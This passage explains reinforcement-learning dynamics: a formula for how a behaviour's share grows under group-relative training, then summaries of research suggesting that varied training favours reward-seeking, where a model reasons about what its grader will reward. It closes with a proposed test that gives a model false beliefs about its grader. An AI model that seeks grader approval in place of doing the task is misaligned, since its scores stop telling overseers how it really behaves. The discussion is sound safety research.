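 The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the responses and scores g higher than the alternatives (in standard deviations), its average advantage over the group is g(1 − p), while that of the alternatives is −gp. Each has an effect in proportion to how often it occurs, so the log-odds of the behaviour grow at a rate of about

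k × p × g(1 − p) + k × (1 − p) × gp = 2kgp(1 − p),

where k is a constant that depends on the training method. For a behaviour in 1% of responses, this rate is about 25 times lower than for an equally useful behaviour in half of them. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends on how common it was before reinforcement learning as well as on its reward.

*Physics of RL* applies this kind of reasoning to reward-seeking. In its mathematical model, an agent can either use a method specific to one environment or think about what the grader will reward. Specific methods may be easier to learn when there are few environments. With a hundred environments, thinking about the grader can improve through practice in all of them, while a specific method may improve only in its own. More varied training then favours reward-seeking, even if it was rare at first. This result holds only if reward-seeking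 gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific methods. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, and one commenter points out that general skills such as arithmetic also transfer well without being reward-seeking.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). The framework, which they tested on language models, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

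Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that can all lead to the behaviour that training favours, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. This supports the idea that rewards can shape an agent's general character, but a model that had learned to look for what graders approve of might also do well on such benchmarks. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give the model false beliefs about what its grader rewards and see whether the good behaviour remains.
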